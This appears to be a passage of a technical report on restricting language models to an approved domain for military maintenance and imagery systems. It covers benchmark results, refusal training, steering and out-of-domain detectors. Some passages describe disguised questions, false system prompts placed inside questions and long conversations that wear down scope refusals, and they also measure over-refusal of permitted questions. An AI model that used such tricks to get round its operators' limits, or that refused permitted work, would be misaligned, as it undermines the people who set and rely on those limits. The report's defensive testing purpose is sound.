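| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Direct outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused | Score |
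|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.05 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.93 |
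| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.84 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of questions outside the domain, disguised or not, and accepted about 95% or more of the permitted ones. None of the open-weight models came close to doing both. Qwen-3 (235B) was almost perfect on permitted and direct outside questions but answered 71% of the disguised ones. Mistral (24B) refused more of the disguised questions but also more than a quarter of the permitted ones. This matters because an armed force that wants to run a model on its own isolated computers may have to choose an open-weight one.

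Some closed models also did poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the direct questions from outside the domain, and GPT-4o mini rejected 35% of the permitted ones. A good result for a supplier's largest model therefore may not hold for its small, cheap one.

The averages in the paper's text are less dependable than its tables. The introduction gives a miss rate of 12.24% on direct out-of-domain questions, but the discussion gives a refusal rate of only about 64%, which implies a miss rate of 36%. In the main table, the 12 open-weight models refuse about 70% on average in English. Some of the Chinese and Hindi scores also don't match the scoring formula. Google's Gemma-3 (27B) has a published score of 22.26 in Chinese, but the formula gives about 45 from its three rates. The separate rates are also more useful than the scores because they show which kind of error a model makes.

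These results are from 2025, and no published OffTopicEval figures for 2026 models have been found. In June 2026, declare-lab's *OffTopicEval* project page still listed no closed model newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The results show how widely models of one generation differed, but a buyer can't use them to judge how a current model would perform.

### Reasoning and repeated questions

Lei and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen-3 that answer immediately with versions that write out their reasoning first. They concluded that reasoning makes a model more likely to accept questions outside its domain, perhaps because it generates justifications for accepting them. The English results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests.

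| Size of Qwen-3 | Direct refused, no reasoning | Direct refused, with reasoning | Disguised refused, no reasoning | Disguised refused, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 96.5% | 37.9% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| 30B | 81.9% | 99.5% | 24.0% | 93.1% |
| 14B | 98.6% | 60.5% | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| 8B | 99.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 5.9% |
| 4B | 59.6% | 92.1% | 9.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.7B | 18.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
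| 0.6B | 36.7% | 9.9% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Reasoning made five of the seven sizes worse at refusing direct questions, often by a lot, but the 30B and 4B models improved greatly. For those two sizes, the researchers used separately trained models with and without reasoning. For each of the other five, they list a single model, presumably run with reasoning switched on and off. Switching reasoning on in the same model may therefore weaken its refusals, while training a separate reasoning model may strengthen them. Seven models from one family can't settle this, but the results do show that a model needs retesting when its reasoning setting changes.

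Most of these trials consisted of a single question, but a mechanic may ask an assistant questions all afternoon. In another experiment with the human-resources assistant, the researchers began with a disguised question that the model had already accepted, then asked more questions outside its domain. Llama-3.3 (70B) then refused 53% of direct questions, down from 99.6%, and 3% of disguised ones, down from 69%.

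All five models in this experiment became worse at refusing disguised questions. On direct questions, three models got worse, Mistral (24B) barely changed and Gemma-3 (27B) improved slightly. Asking a run of ordinary permitted questions first also weakened refusals in several models. Testers who start a new conversation for every question will therefore tend to overestimate how often some models refuse in real use.

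### How far the benchmark applies to defence

The out-of-domain questions come from a school-style exam. A question about prehistory is far outside a banking assistant's domain, and the disguise changes its form more than its subject. None of the exam questions resembles a mechanic's request for the wheel-nut torque of an unapproved variant, which looks like a permitted question even without a disguise. A model that refuses 99% of the exam questions may still answer most questions like the mechanic's.

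Some of the exam questions may fall inside an assistant's domain. A small language model screened each question against only one randomly chosen assistant, but the researchers then used the question with all 21. A nutrition question that is clearly irrelevant to hotel booking may be reasonable for an assistant that helps patients, yet the benchmark would count answering it as a failure.

There is also little evidence of how any one assistant handles permitted questions. With no failures in 50 questions, testers can rule out only failure rates above 5.8%. Pooling the 21 assistants gives 1,050 questions and a much tighter estimate, but a buyer who wants one assistant can't assume it behaves like the average.

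The averages appear to hide large differences between assistants. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 4.21% of disguised questions in English across all the assistants, but the starting figure for the human-resources assistant was 68.92%. If both figures come from the same setup, the other 20 assistants averaged about 1%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 95.24% is almost exactly 20/21, the rate it would have if it refused every disguised question as 20 of the assistants and none as the other. That may be a coincidence, and only separate results for each assistant could show whether it is.

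The scoring causes a different problem for a defence user, because a harmonic mean treats both errors alike. Consider two systems:

- System A accepts 99% of permitted questions and refuses 81% of outside ones.
- System B accepts 81% of permitted questions and refuses 99% of outside ones.

A and B both score 89.1, but A wrongly rejects 1% of questions inside the domain and wrongly accepts 19% of those outside it, while B's rates are the reverse. Suppose that one question in ten comes from outside the domain, that a false rejection does 1 unit of harm and that a false acceptance does k units. The average harm per question is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19k for A, and 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.01k for B. These are equal when k is 9, so an organisation should choose A if a false acceptance is less than nine times as harmful as a false rejection, and B if it is more. An organisation that expects a larger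 share of outside questions would switch to B at a lower value of k.

The score also weights disguised and direct questions equally, which gives disguised questions too much weight if users are mostly honest and too little if an opponent can reach the system. Lei and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for safety. By further altering an out-of-domain question, they got both a Claude Opus model and ChatGPT-5 to answer a coding question that the system prompt had forbidden.

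A false acceptance isn't always a wrong answer. Llama-3.3 (70B) answered 83.5% of a set of the original exam questions correctly, and 71.3% after the researchers disguised them for the banking assistant. The benchmark measures whether a model follows its instructions about scope. Testers also need to measure how often its out-of-scope answers are wrong, because the cost k depends on both.

### Boundary tests for the two example systems

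Most of the image model's limits are numbers, so testers can try values just inside and just outside each one. The system should label a picture taken at 1,190 metres and withhold the label for one taken at 1,210. It should accept a weather report that is 59 minutes old and reject one that is 61 minutes old. Testers should also leave out camera codes and enter faulty altimeter readings, because the checks depend on those values. These tests cover the software around the neural network, and testers can run thousands of them without flying a drone.

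The network needs extra real pictures from just inside the limits. Its accuracy is likely to be lowest there, and a random sample of flights may contain few pictures taken at the highest permitted altitude or in the weakest permitted light.

For the maintenance assistant, testers can write pairs of questions that differ in one important detail. For example, one question could ask for a setting on the approved Mark 3 and the other for the same setting on the unapproved Mark 2. The assistant should answer the first and decline the second. Other pairs could use a current and an outdated edition of the manual, or a bolt substitute that the manual lists and one that it doesn't. Testers need 299 correct refusals in a row to rule out a false-acceptance rate of 1% or more on Mark 2 questions, the same number of correct answers they would need to rule out that error rate inside the domain.

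Some expected replies are neither a full answer nor a refusal. If a mechanic reports brake fluid in one eye, the system should give the manual's warning and add no treatment advice of its own. A reply that only apologises is a false rejection, and one that adds advice to the warning is a false acceptance. People who understand the rulings should therefore score a sample of the replies by hand.

Testers should ask some of the questions from outside the domain late in long conversations, including some after the assistant has answered a question it should have refused. They also need to repeat the tests with every new model, which could mean every month under the department's 30-day schedule. Software can ask several thousand questions overnight, but a supplier that sees the same questions every month can train its model to pass them, so testers need to keep a reserve of unseen questions and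 replace any they disclose.

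## Restricting a language model by instruction and by training

If boundary tests show that a language model answers too many questions outside its operating domain, its developers can change its instructions, train it to refuse, or try to remove the unwanted ability. Each successive method costs more and needs deeper access to the model. Developers can also put a separate classifier in front of the model without changing the model itself.

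### System prompts and reminders

A system prompt costs almost nothing, and customers can write one without access to the model's weights. Instructing the model to stay within a domain makes it more likely to refuse questions outside that domain. The instruction doesn't guarantee compliance, and its effect depends on how well the developers trained the model to follow such instructions.

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's question weakens the system prompt's effect because the question comes immediately before the reply. They used OffTopicEval, their test of whether assistants stay in scope, to try two reminders that software can append to every question. The first, P-ground, tells the model to forget the text above, concentrate on the system prompt and then respond. The second, Q-ground, tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form and answer that.

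| Model | Reminder | Permitted questions accepted | Direct outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | None | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| | Rewrite | 91.4% | 96.5% | 37.1% | 77.2 |
| | Focus | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| | Rewrite | 98.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% | 92.2 |
| | Focus | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% | 91.9 |
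| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| | Rewrite | 81.9% | 100% | 70.6% | 83.6 |
| | Focus | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% | 71.4 |

The paper's text swaps the two reminders when it discusses GPT-5 and Gemini, so these figures follow its tables.

Adding a one-sentence focus reminder moved Llama-3.3 from among the worst models to nearly the level of the best, and made it refuse very few more permitted questions. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer. If one question in ten comes from outside the domain and half of those are disguised, the reminder is worthwhile for Gemini only when a false acceptance does more than about 12.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. For Llama-3.3, it is worthwhile even when a false acceptance does only a quarter as much harm as a false rejection.

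The effect also varies with language. The focus reminder raised Mistral (24B)'s acceptance of permitted questions from 73% to 80% in English, but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A multinational force would have to test a reminder in every language its mechanics use.

Rewording the limit may achieve little. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, in security work with a defined boundary. In some runs the agents received the boundary in a casual message, and in others in a formal brief with numbered rules. The rate at which they crossed it differed by 0.4 percentage points between the two (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +1.8), while the models differed from one another by more than 50 points. A developer with a weak model may therefore gain more by replacing it than by rewording its prompt. Lei and colleagues'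 reminders had larger effects, perhaps because they added a new instruction after the question rather than rephrasing the old one.

Neither reminder gives the model more knowledge of the domain. The rewrite reminder exposes a disguised question, but the question about the unapproved Mark 2 isn't disguised. The model can decline it only if the system prompt lists the approved variants and the model checks the question against that list.

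### Four ways to train a refusal

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) compares a system prompt with four methods that need access to the model's internals. Most of the experiments used 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 requests that the model should refuse.

Supervised fine-tuning pairs each request with the desired reply. Permitted requests come with good answers, and the others with the sentence "I cannot answer that." Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is

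L = L_answer + λ · L_refuse

L_answer is large when the model gives the good answers a low probability, and L_refuse is large when it gives the refusals a low probability. The factor λ sets the balance between them, and the researchers left it at 1.

Preference training gives the model two replies to each request, an answer and a refusal, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The answer is the better reply if the request is within the permitted domain, and the refusal is better if the request is outside it.

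A probe is a small network that uses a language model's internal activity, the numbers passing between its layers, to decide whether a request is permitted, without changing the model. The researchers averaged each layer's activity over the tokens, joined the averages into one list and trained a two-layer probe on it. The probe acts as a scope gate because the language model replies only if the probe accepts the request.

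Circuit breakers damage the model's processing of outside requests, so that it can't produce a sensible answer. Let h(q) be the internal activity that request q caused before training, and h′(q) the activity it causes now. Training reduces two terms:

L_keep = ‖h(q) − h′(q)‖², for permitted requests

L_break = max(0, cos(h(q), h′(q))), for requests to refuse

The first term is the squared distance between the old and new activity, so it penalises any change in how the model processes permitted requests. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the old activity were the two numbers (3, 4), leaving it unchanged would give a loss of 1, while changing it to (4, −3) would give a loss of 0. The total loss is α(t)·L_keep + β(t)·L_break, where the weights α and β vary during training.

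Later layers can make little use of the perpendicular activity. When the researchers asked a model with circuit breakers to write a letter to its younger self, it produced "words words TV" and then repeated "TV". Such output would not help a mechanic, so software around the model has to recognise it and replace it with a proper refusal and a fallback.

### Requests unlike the refused examples

The researchers tested all the methods on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles, and trained the model to refuse two others, mathematical word problems and program execution. In the other experiment, they swapped the permitted and refused tasks. They then tested the model on new requests of the kinds used in training and on requests of other kinds.

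| Method | Two refused kinds: permitted requests refused | Seen kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused | Six refused kinds: permitted requests refused | Seen kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
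| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 26% | 100% | 64% |

Every trained method refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds it had seen in training, so a developer who tested only those kinds would think the problem was nearly solved. On unseen kinds, a model fine-tuned to refuse two kinds of request refused 28% of requests, compared with 42% for the system prompt alone. These averages are rough because there were apparently only two unseen kinds, question answering and general requests such as recipes. For example, the published spread around the 79% average for circuit breakers is 23 points either way.

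This is probably because training doesn't specify what the refused examples have in common. If they all concern mathematics or program execution, the model can reduce its loss by learning to refuse those two subjects, which doesn't teach it to refuse a request for a recipe. As the examples become more varied, rules about particular subjects no longer suffice, and refusing whatever isn't permitted becomes the simpler rule. Yunis and colleagues tested this with a model permitted only to judge the sentiment of texts. When they included more kinds of refused request without increasing the total number of examples, fine-tuning became much better at teaching the model to refuse unseen requests.

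Circuit breakers did relatively well when there were few kinds of request to refuse and less well when there were many. They alter the model's internal activity throughout a request, whereas fine-tuning and preference training alter it mainly near the end, so the effects of circuit breakers may spread more easily to unfamiliar requests. When there are many kinds to refuse, training must make many different patterns of activity perpendicular at once, which the researchers suspect is hard.

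The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works best with varied examples and circuit breakers with uniform ones. The table supports this only in part, because after training on six kinds of examples, circuit breakers still refused far more unseen requests than fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning almost never refused a permitted request, and in the experiment with six permitted tasks it raised the average quality score of answers from 0.25 to 0.46 out of 1. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25. They preserve the model's existing behaviour on permitted requests, including its false refusals.

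### Near examples, attacks and later evidence

For the maintenance assistant, refused examples should include both unrelated requests, such as medicine, law, poetry and programming, and questions that closely resemble permitted ones. Yunis and colleagues restricted a model to summarising news and trained it to refuse other kinds of summary. All the trained methods refused those summaries well if training had included similar examples. But when other summaries were the only refused examples, circuit breakers failed badly on unrelated requests. The Mark 2 question is closer to the boundary of the permitted domain than any request in this experiment.

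Collecting the examples need not be a large task, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128, although results varied between tasks. Circuit breakers needed much more adjustment than fine-tuning, and small changes in the number of training steps could change their performance a lot. Probes were easier to train but worked poorly on a model with one billion weights. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning and probes unless the refused examples are very uniform.

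They also tried to get the Mistral model to ignore its restrictions, for example by putting a false system prompt inside a question or by starting with a permitted exchange. The system prompt and fine-tuning worked poorly against these attempts. Probes and circuit breakers worked better, but no method was close to perfect.

The three main models in the study had seven or eight billion parameters and are now old. No one seems to have published a replication on a large current model. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues were less hopeful in a later LessWrong post. They concluded that single models still struggle to recognise out-of-scope requests, even with circuit breakers or when trained to put the operator's instructions above the user's.

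Newer evidence confirms that refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but false rejections on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. XSTest is a set of questions that includes harmless ones with alarming words. A maintenance assistant with the same fault might refuse the fire-suppression question.

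The same work found a gap in a common way of producing training data, in which the model writes its own refusals. With one attempt per request, the model produced no usable refusal for 8,009 requests, about 20% of the pool, and the procedure silently dropped them. These are probably the requests the model is most likely to answer, so they are the most important to keep. Completing the data reduced the number of requests without a usable refusal to 79.

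### Steering internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers record the activity that accompanies two kinds of behaviour, such as refusing and answering, and subtract the average for answering from the average for refusing. Adding the difference to the model's activity during a new request should push it towards refusal.

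Lei and colleagues tried this on three small models, each acting as a banking assistant and a medical scheduler. The largest gain was 17 points in the OffTopicEval score, for the banking assistant on Qwen-3 (4B). That assistant still answered more than half of the disguised outside questions, and its acceptance of permitted questions fell from 97% to 91%. The researchers reported each model's best setting after searching many layers and strengths, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

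Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, developed a more selective version for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Someone might use such a model to question aerial photographs. For each outside question, they recorded the activity with and without the refusal "Sorry," appended. If v_refuse and v_answer are the two averages, the steering vector and the target activity are

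s = v_refuse − v_answer

h_target = h + λs

where λ sets the strength of the push. A small added network learns to move the activity towards h_target for outside questions and leave it almost unchanged for permitted ones. One term in its loss pushes the average changes for the two groups to be perpendicular. When the researchers removed that term, one model's false rejections in a biology test rose from 0% to 97%, because the network pushed almost everything towards refusal.

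They tested four models of 7 to 13 billion weights on questions from two collections, ScienceQA and MMMU, with 200 permitted and 200 outside examples for training. Human reviewers counted the refusals:

| Method | Outside ScienceQA questions refused | Outside MMMU questions refused | Highest false rejection in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0–2.5% | 2–28.5% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5–100% | 8–98% | 46.5% |
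| Selective steering | 83.5–99.5% | 79.5–97.5% | 10.5% |

In one mathematics test, a model restricted only by a prompt refused 35% of the permitted questions and 18% of the outside ones, so its refusals were a misleading sign of scope. Selective steering, using the same examples as fine-tuning, did far better, but the training and test questions came from the same pool. The results are therefore comparable with the "seen kinds" columns for Mistral-7B and don't show what happens with a new kind of outside question.

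### Removing an ability

A model trained to refuse medical questions may still contain most of its medical knowledge. Delcourt and colleagues say that people can often easily manipulate such a model to recover that knowledge. In a workshop with honest users, the greater risk may be that later fine-tuning on new manuals accidentally weakens the refusals.

A developer could instead try to produce a model that lacks the ability. Training a narrow model from scratch on permitted material gives it little chance to learn anything else. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a large one's output probabilities on permitted inputs, which exposes it to little of the large model's knowledge of other subjects. Pruning deletes the parts of an existing network that contribute least to the permitted task, and unlearning trains the network further to erase an ability while preserving the rest.

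The first obstacle is that a narrow skill may depend on broader ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrated this by training networks to classify the number of ones at certain positions in a string as odd or even. Four simple versions of the task each used four positions, and a combined version used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions together, 27 learned the combined one, but none of the 40 trained on the combined version alone had learned it after two billion examples.

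A network can solve the simple puzzles first and combine their results, which is much easier than learning the 16-position rule directly. The puzzle is contrived, and the researchers point out that self-driving cars don't need training on large collections of text. The image model could probably be narrow from the start too. The maintenance assistant has to understand ordinary English before it can understand a mechanic, and a few manuals aren't enough to train it to do that.

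Pruning has a different problem, which is that one part of a network can serve several skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of these puzzles and tried to keep only the skill for one. They scored each neuron, a small unit of the network, by how much removing it changed the loss on the wanted puzzles, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Brief retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted skill. The amount recovered varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

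They got better results by adding a penalty before pruning, while training on the wanted puzzles alone:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Here θᵢ is a single weight and g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron. The square root makes the penalty favour switching off whole neurons over slightly shrinking all of them. With this penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons from the network they describe in detail, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

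The evidence for language models is weaker. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code, then retrained it briefly. This needed less data than distilling a new model or training one from scratch. Deleting neurons at random eventually worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring ones, which suggests the model had no distinct set of Python neurons to keep. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether it lost its other abilities.

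Removing an ability from a model, even successfully, doesn't train the model to decline questions that require it. A maintenance assistant without medical knowledge can still answer a question about burns, but its answer is more likely to be wrong. It may also be worse at recognising that a question is medical. A developer who removes an ability therefore still needs refusals or a scope gate. To check the removal, testers can briefly retrain the model on the unwanted subject and compare its progress with that of a similar model that never learned the subject. If the first model improves much faster, it had kept some of the ability.

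### Choosing a method

Developers of the maintenance assistant should first test a good system prompt on the model they plan to use, since some models need little else. If the prompt fails and they have the model's weights, they should probably put their effort into collecting varied examples of refused requests rather than into a complicated training method. The table gives a first method to try, and developers should use tests at the domain's boundary to decide whether to keep it.

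| Access to the model | Examples available | Tolerance for false rejection | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out only | Test questions only | Low | System prompt, adding a reminder only if permitted questions still get answers |
| Text in and out only | Test questions only | High | System prompt with the focus reminder |
| Weights | Many kinds of refused request, near and far | Low | Supervised fine-tuning |
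| Weights | Few kinds of refused request | Low | Preference training, after checking that the quality of answers holds up |
| Weights | Few kinds of refused request | High | Probe, or circuit breakers if the developers can spend time adjusting them |
| Weights of a vision-language model | A few hundred requests of the kinds expected in use | Low to moderate | Selective steering |
| Weights, or the means to train a new model | Plenty of permitted material, and outside questions to test the removal | Depends on the refusal method added | A narrow model for a simple image task; pruning with the group penalty, as an experiment, for a language model |

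## Detecting inputs from outside the domain

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and put a scope gate in front of it. Ordinary software can check limits such as altitude and serial number. For limits on what a picture shows or what a question is about, a gate computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ:

accept x if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise decline and use the fallback

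A higher score means the input looks more like a permitted one. Developers can set the threshold τ without any outside examples. If they sort 1,000 permitted questions by score and set τ just above the 50th lowest score, the gate falsely rejects 5% of them. This doesn't measure how many outside questions will pass.

Most of these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is to a model, which is only a proxy for whether the written domain permits it. For example, a question about treating a burn is familiar to the model even though the domain forbids it.

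### Scores from a classifier's output

The simplest score for a classifier is its highest softmax probability, s(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this score is misleading by itself. The paper's digit classifier gave random noise an average score of 91%, but it tended to score real digits even higher, so a threshold could still separate most of the noise from the digits.

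The blind spot is the one that the barn exposed earlier: the probabilities don't show whether every label scored badly. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

s(x) = −E(x) = T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

T is a constant, usually 1. The barn's scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give a negative energy of 2.24. Lowering all three by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged but cuts the negative energy to −7.76. Training tends to raise the correct label's score on familiar pictures, which makes their negative energy high.

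In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a top probability, or softmax score, of 1.00 to a permitted photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The negative energies of the two images were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of outside pictures, thresholds set to accept 95% of permitted pictures also accepted 51% of outside pictures with the softmax score and 33% with energy. Further training with miscellaneous photographs as outside examples reduced the 33% to 3%.

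Energy-based detection fails when an outside object closely resembles a listed one, such as an inflatable decoy designed to look like a tank. It can also fail on inputs very far from the training data. In the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, the winning label's score can grow without limit as an input becomes more extreme, and the negative energy grows with it.

### Distance inside the model

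Just before its last step, a classifier represents each picture as a list of numbers, f(x). Training pictures of one type tend to form a cluster. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score a new picture by its distance from the nearest cluster:

s(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average for type c, and Σ describes how the numbers vary around those averages. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures vary little. Suppose two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

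Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of house numbers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of permitted pictures. The softmax score detected 32% of the house numbers, and the basic distance detected 55%. Altering each picture slightly before scoring it and combining distances from several layers raised the distance method's detection rate to 96%.

The distance reflects only features the network has learned. If the network distinguishes tanks from trucks by their tracks and turrets, an unlisted vehicle with tracks and a turret may fall in the middle of the tank cluster. Lee and colleagues also showed that developers can add a new type to such a classifier by computing its average and updating Σ, without retraining the network. That could help when an enemy fields a new vehicle, although someone must first notice the vehicle and collect pictures of it.

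Distance-based detection also works for text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) applied it to a general language model without fine-tuning the model on the permitted texts, and reported near-perfect detection when the outside texts came from a different collection.

### Comparing a general model with a tuned one

Multiplying a language model's token probabilities gives a probability for a whole question. This probability is a poor score for detecting out-of-domain questions, because longer texts and rarer words lower it regardless of subject. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) found a similar problem in models of images and genetic sequences, and reduced it by comparing the model's probability with that of a second model, which represented the background.

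Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a general language model as that background and compare it with the same model after fine-tuning on permitted text. Written so that a high score means permitted, their ratio is

s(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_general(x)

Suppose a maintenance question has a log probability of −30 under the tuned model and −40 under the general one, and a cookery question has −27 and −25 respectively. On the tuned model's score alone, the cookery question ranks higher, perhaps because it is shorter. The ratio score ranks the maintenance question higher, at 10 against −2 for the cookery question.

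When internet newsgroup posts were the permitted text and film-review sentences were the outside text, plain probability ranked the two almost exactly backwards, while the ratio separated them almost perfectly.

Short questions are harder to judge because they contain little text to compare. Zhang and colleagues had the tuned model write an answer, then scored the question and answer together. One model tuned for mathematics, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, calculated what percentage of states had them. An odd answer like this helps identify an outside question, but the gate can act only after the model has written the answer. A question about the Mark 2 truck would probably get an ordinary-looking answer, so scoring the answer as well may not help. The ratio can also support a formal guarantee, which the next section explains.

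### What AUROC can hide

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen permitted input scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one, with ties counting half. If three permitted inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two outside ones score 6 and 2, the permitted input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

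An organisation has to choose one threshold, but AUROC summarises performance across all of them, including those that would refuse half of all permitted questions. The softmax score that caught only 32% of house numbers had an AUROC of 89.9%, close to the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel loosely label "excellent".

A second measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where detection reaches 95%. The name has two meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for the share of outside inputs that a gate accepts when it accepts 95% of permitted ones. If outside inputs are instead the class to detect, it is the share of permitted inputs that the gate refuses when it catches 95% of outside ones. Buyers need to ask which meaning a supplier is using.

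Neither measure accounts for how rare outside inputs are. Suppose mechanics ask 10,000 questions, 2% of which are outside the domain, and a gate catches 95% of the outside questions while refusing 5% of the rest.

| | Outside questions | Permitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 190 | 490 |
| Answered | 10 | 9,310 |

The gate refuses 680 questions, and 490 of those refusals (72%) are wrong. For at least half of its refusals to be right, it would have to refuse no more than 1.9% of permitted questions while still refusing 95% of those outside the domain.

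The gate may still be worth having if a false acceptance does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false rejection.

### Comparing the question with the system prompt

A gate can also work directly from the written definition of the domain. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained small classifiers to judge whether a question is relevant to a given system prompt. An assistant has no real user questions to train on before it enters service, so they had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and questions, half of them off-topic. A developer can use the resulting gate with a new assistant by giving the gate that assistant's system prompt.

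They tried two designs. A bi-encoder converts the prompt and the question into numbers separately and then compares them, while a cross-encoder processes both texts together. These are some of the results on 17,201 synthetic pairs:

| Method | Share of refusals that were right | Share of off-topic questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| Similarity score without training on the pairs | 97% | 42% |
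| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse | 94% | 97% |

The cross-encoder seems only slightly better than the instruction on a test where half the questions were off-topic. If each method kept its error rates from the test when only 2% of questions were off-topic, about a third of the cross-encoder's refusals would be wrong, compared with about three-quarters of the instruction's.

The same problem affects the threshold. On the balanced data, the cross-encoder's score closely matched the observed frequency of off-topic questions. When only 2% of questions are off-topic, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 2% that the question is off-topic, and a question would need a score of 0.98 to be as likely off-topic as not. The researchers, who work mostly at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, report that thresholds of 0.4 to 0.6 are typical in use. Where most users stay on topic, thresholds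 that low could wrongly reject many questions.

Synthetic questions may also be easier than real ones. On three collections of harmful requests from other sources, paired with random system prompts, the cross-encoder caught 74% to 83% and the bi-encoder 86% to 99%, although the cross-encoder had done better on synthetic data. Most of the work was in English, and the researchers had not yet extended the gate to conversations with several turns.

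The synthetic off-topic questions included requests for Python programs and attempts to discuss hobbies, which are nothing like a question about the Mark 2. Developers of the maintenance assistant could ask for pairs of questions that differ only in the truck's variant or the manual's edition.

### A gate built from layer transitions

Yunis and colleagues' probes use a language model's internal activity to recognise requests from outside the domain, but they need examples of requests to refuse. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, developed a gate that learns from permitted texts alone. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity as a few active features out of about 16,000. One feature, for example, corresponds to company acquisitions.

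The method has four steps:

1. Run a text through the language model and convert the activity at each layer into features, averaged over the tokens.
2. Discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest at each layer.
3. Across the permitted texts, count how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next.
4. Score a new text by how improbable its pairs of features are.

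The estimated probability that feature j follows feature i is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) counts how often the pair occurred, N(i) counts all the pairs that began with i, and D is the number of features. The small constant α keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. The gate takes −log p for each of the 100 pairs between neighbouring layers and averages these values over the whole model. A high average indicates that the text is from outside the domain.

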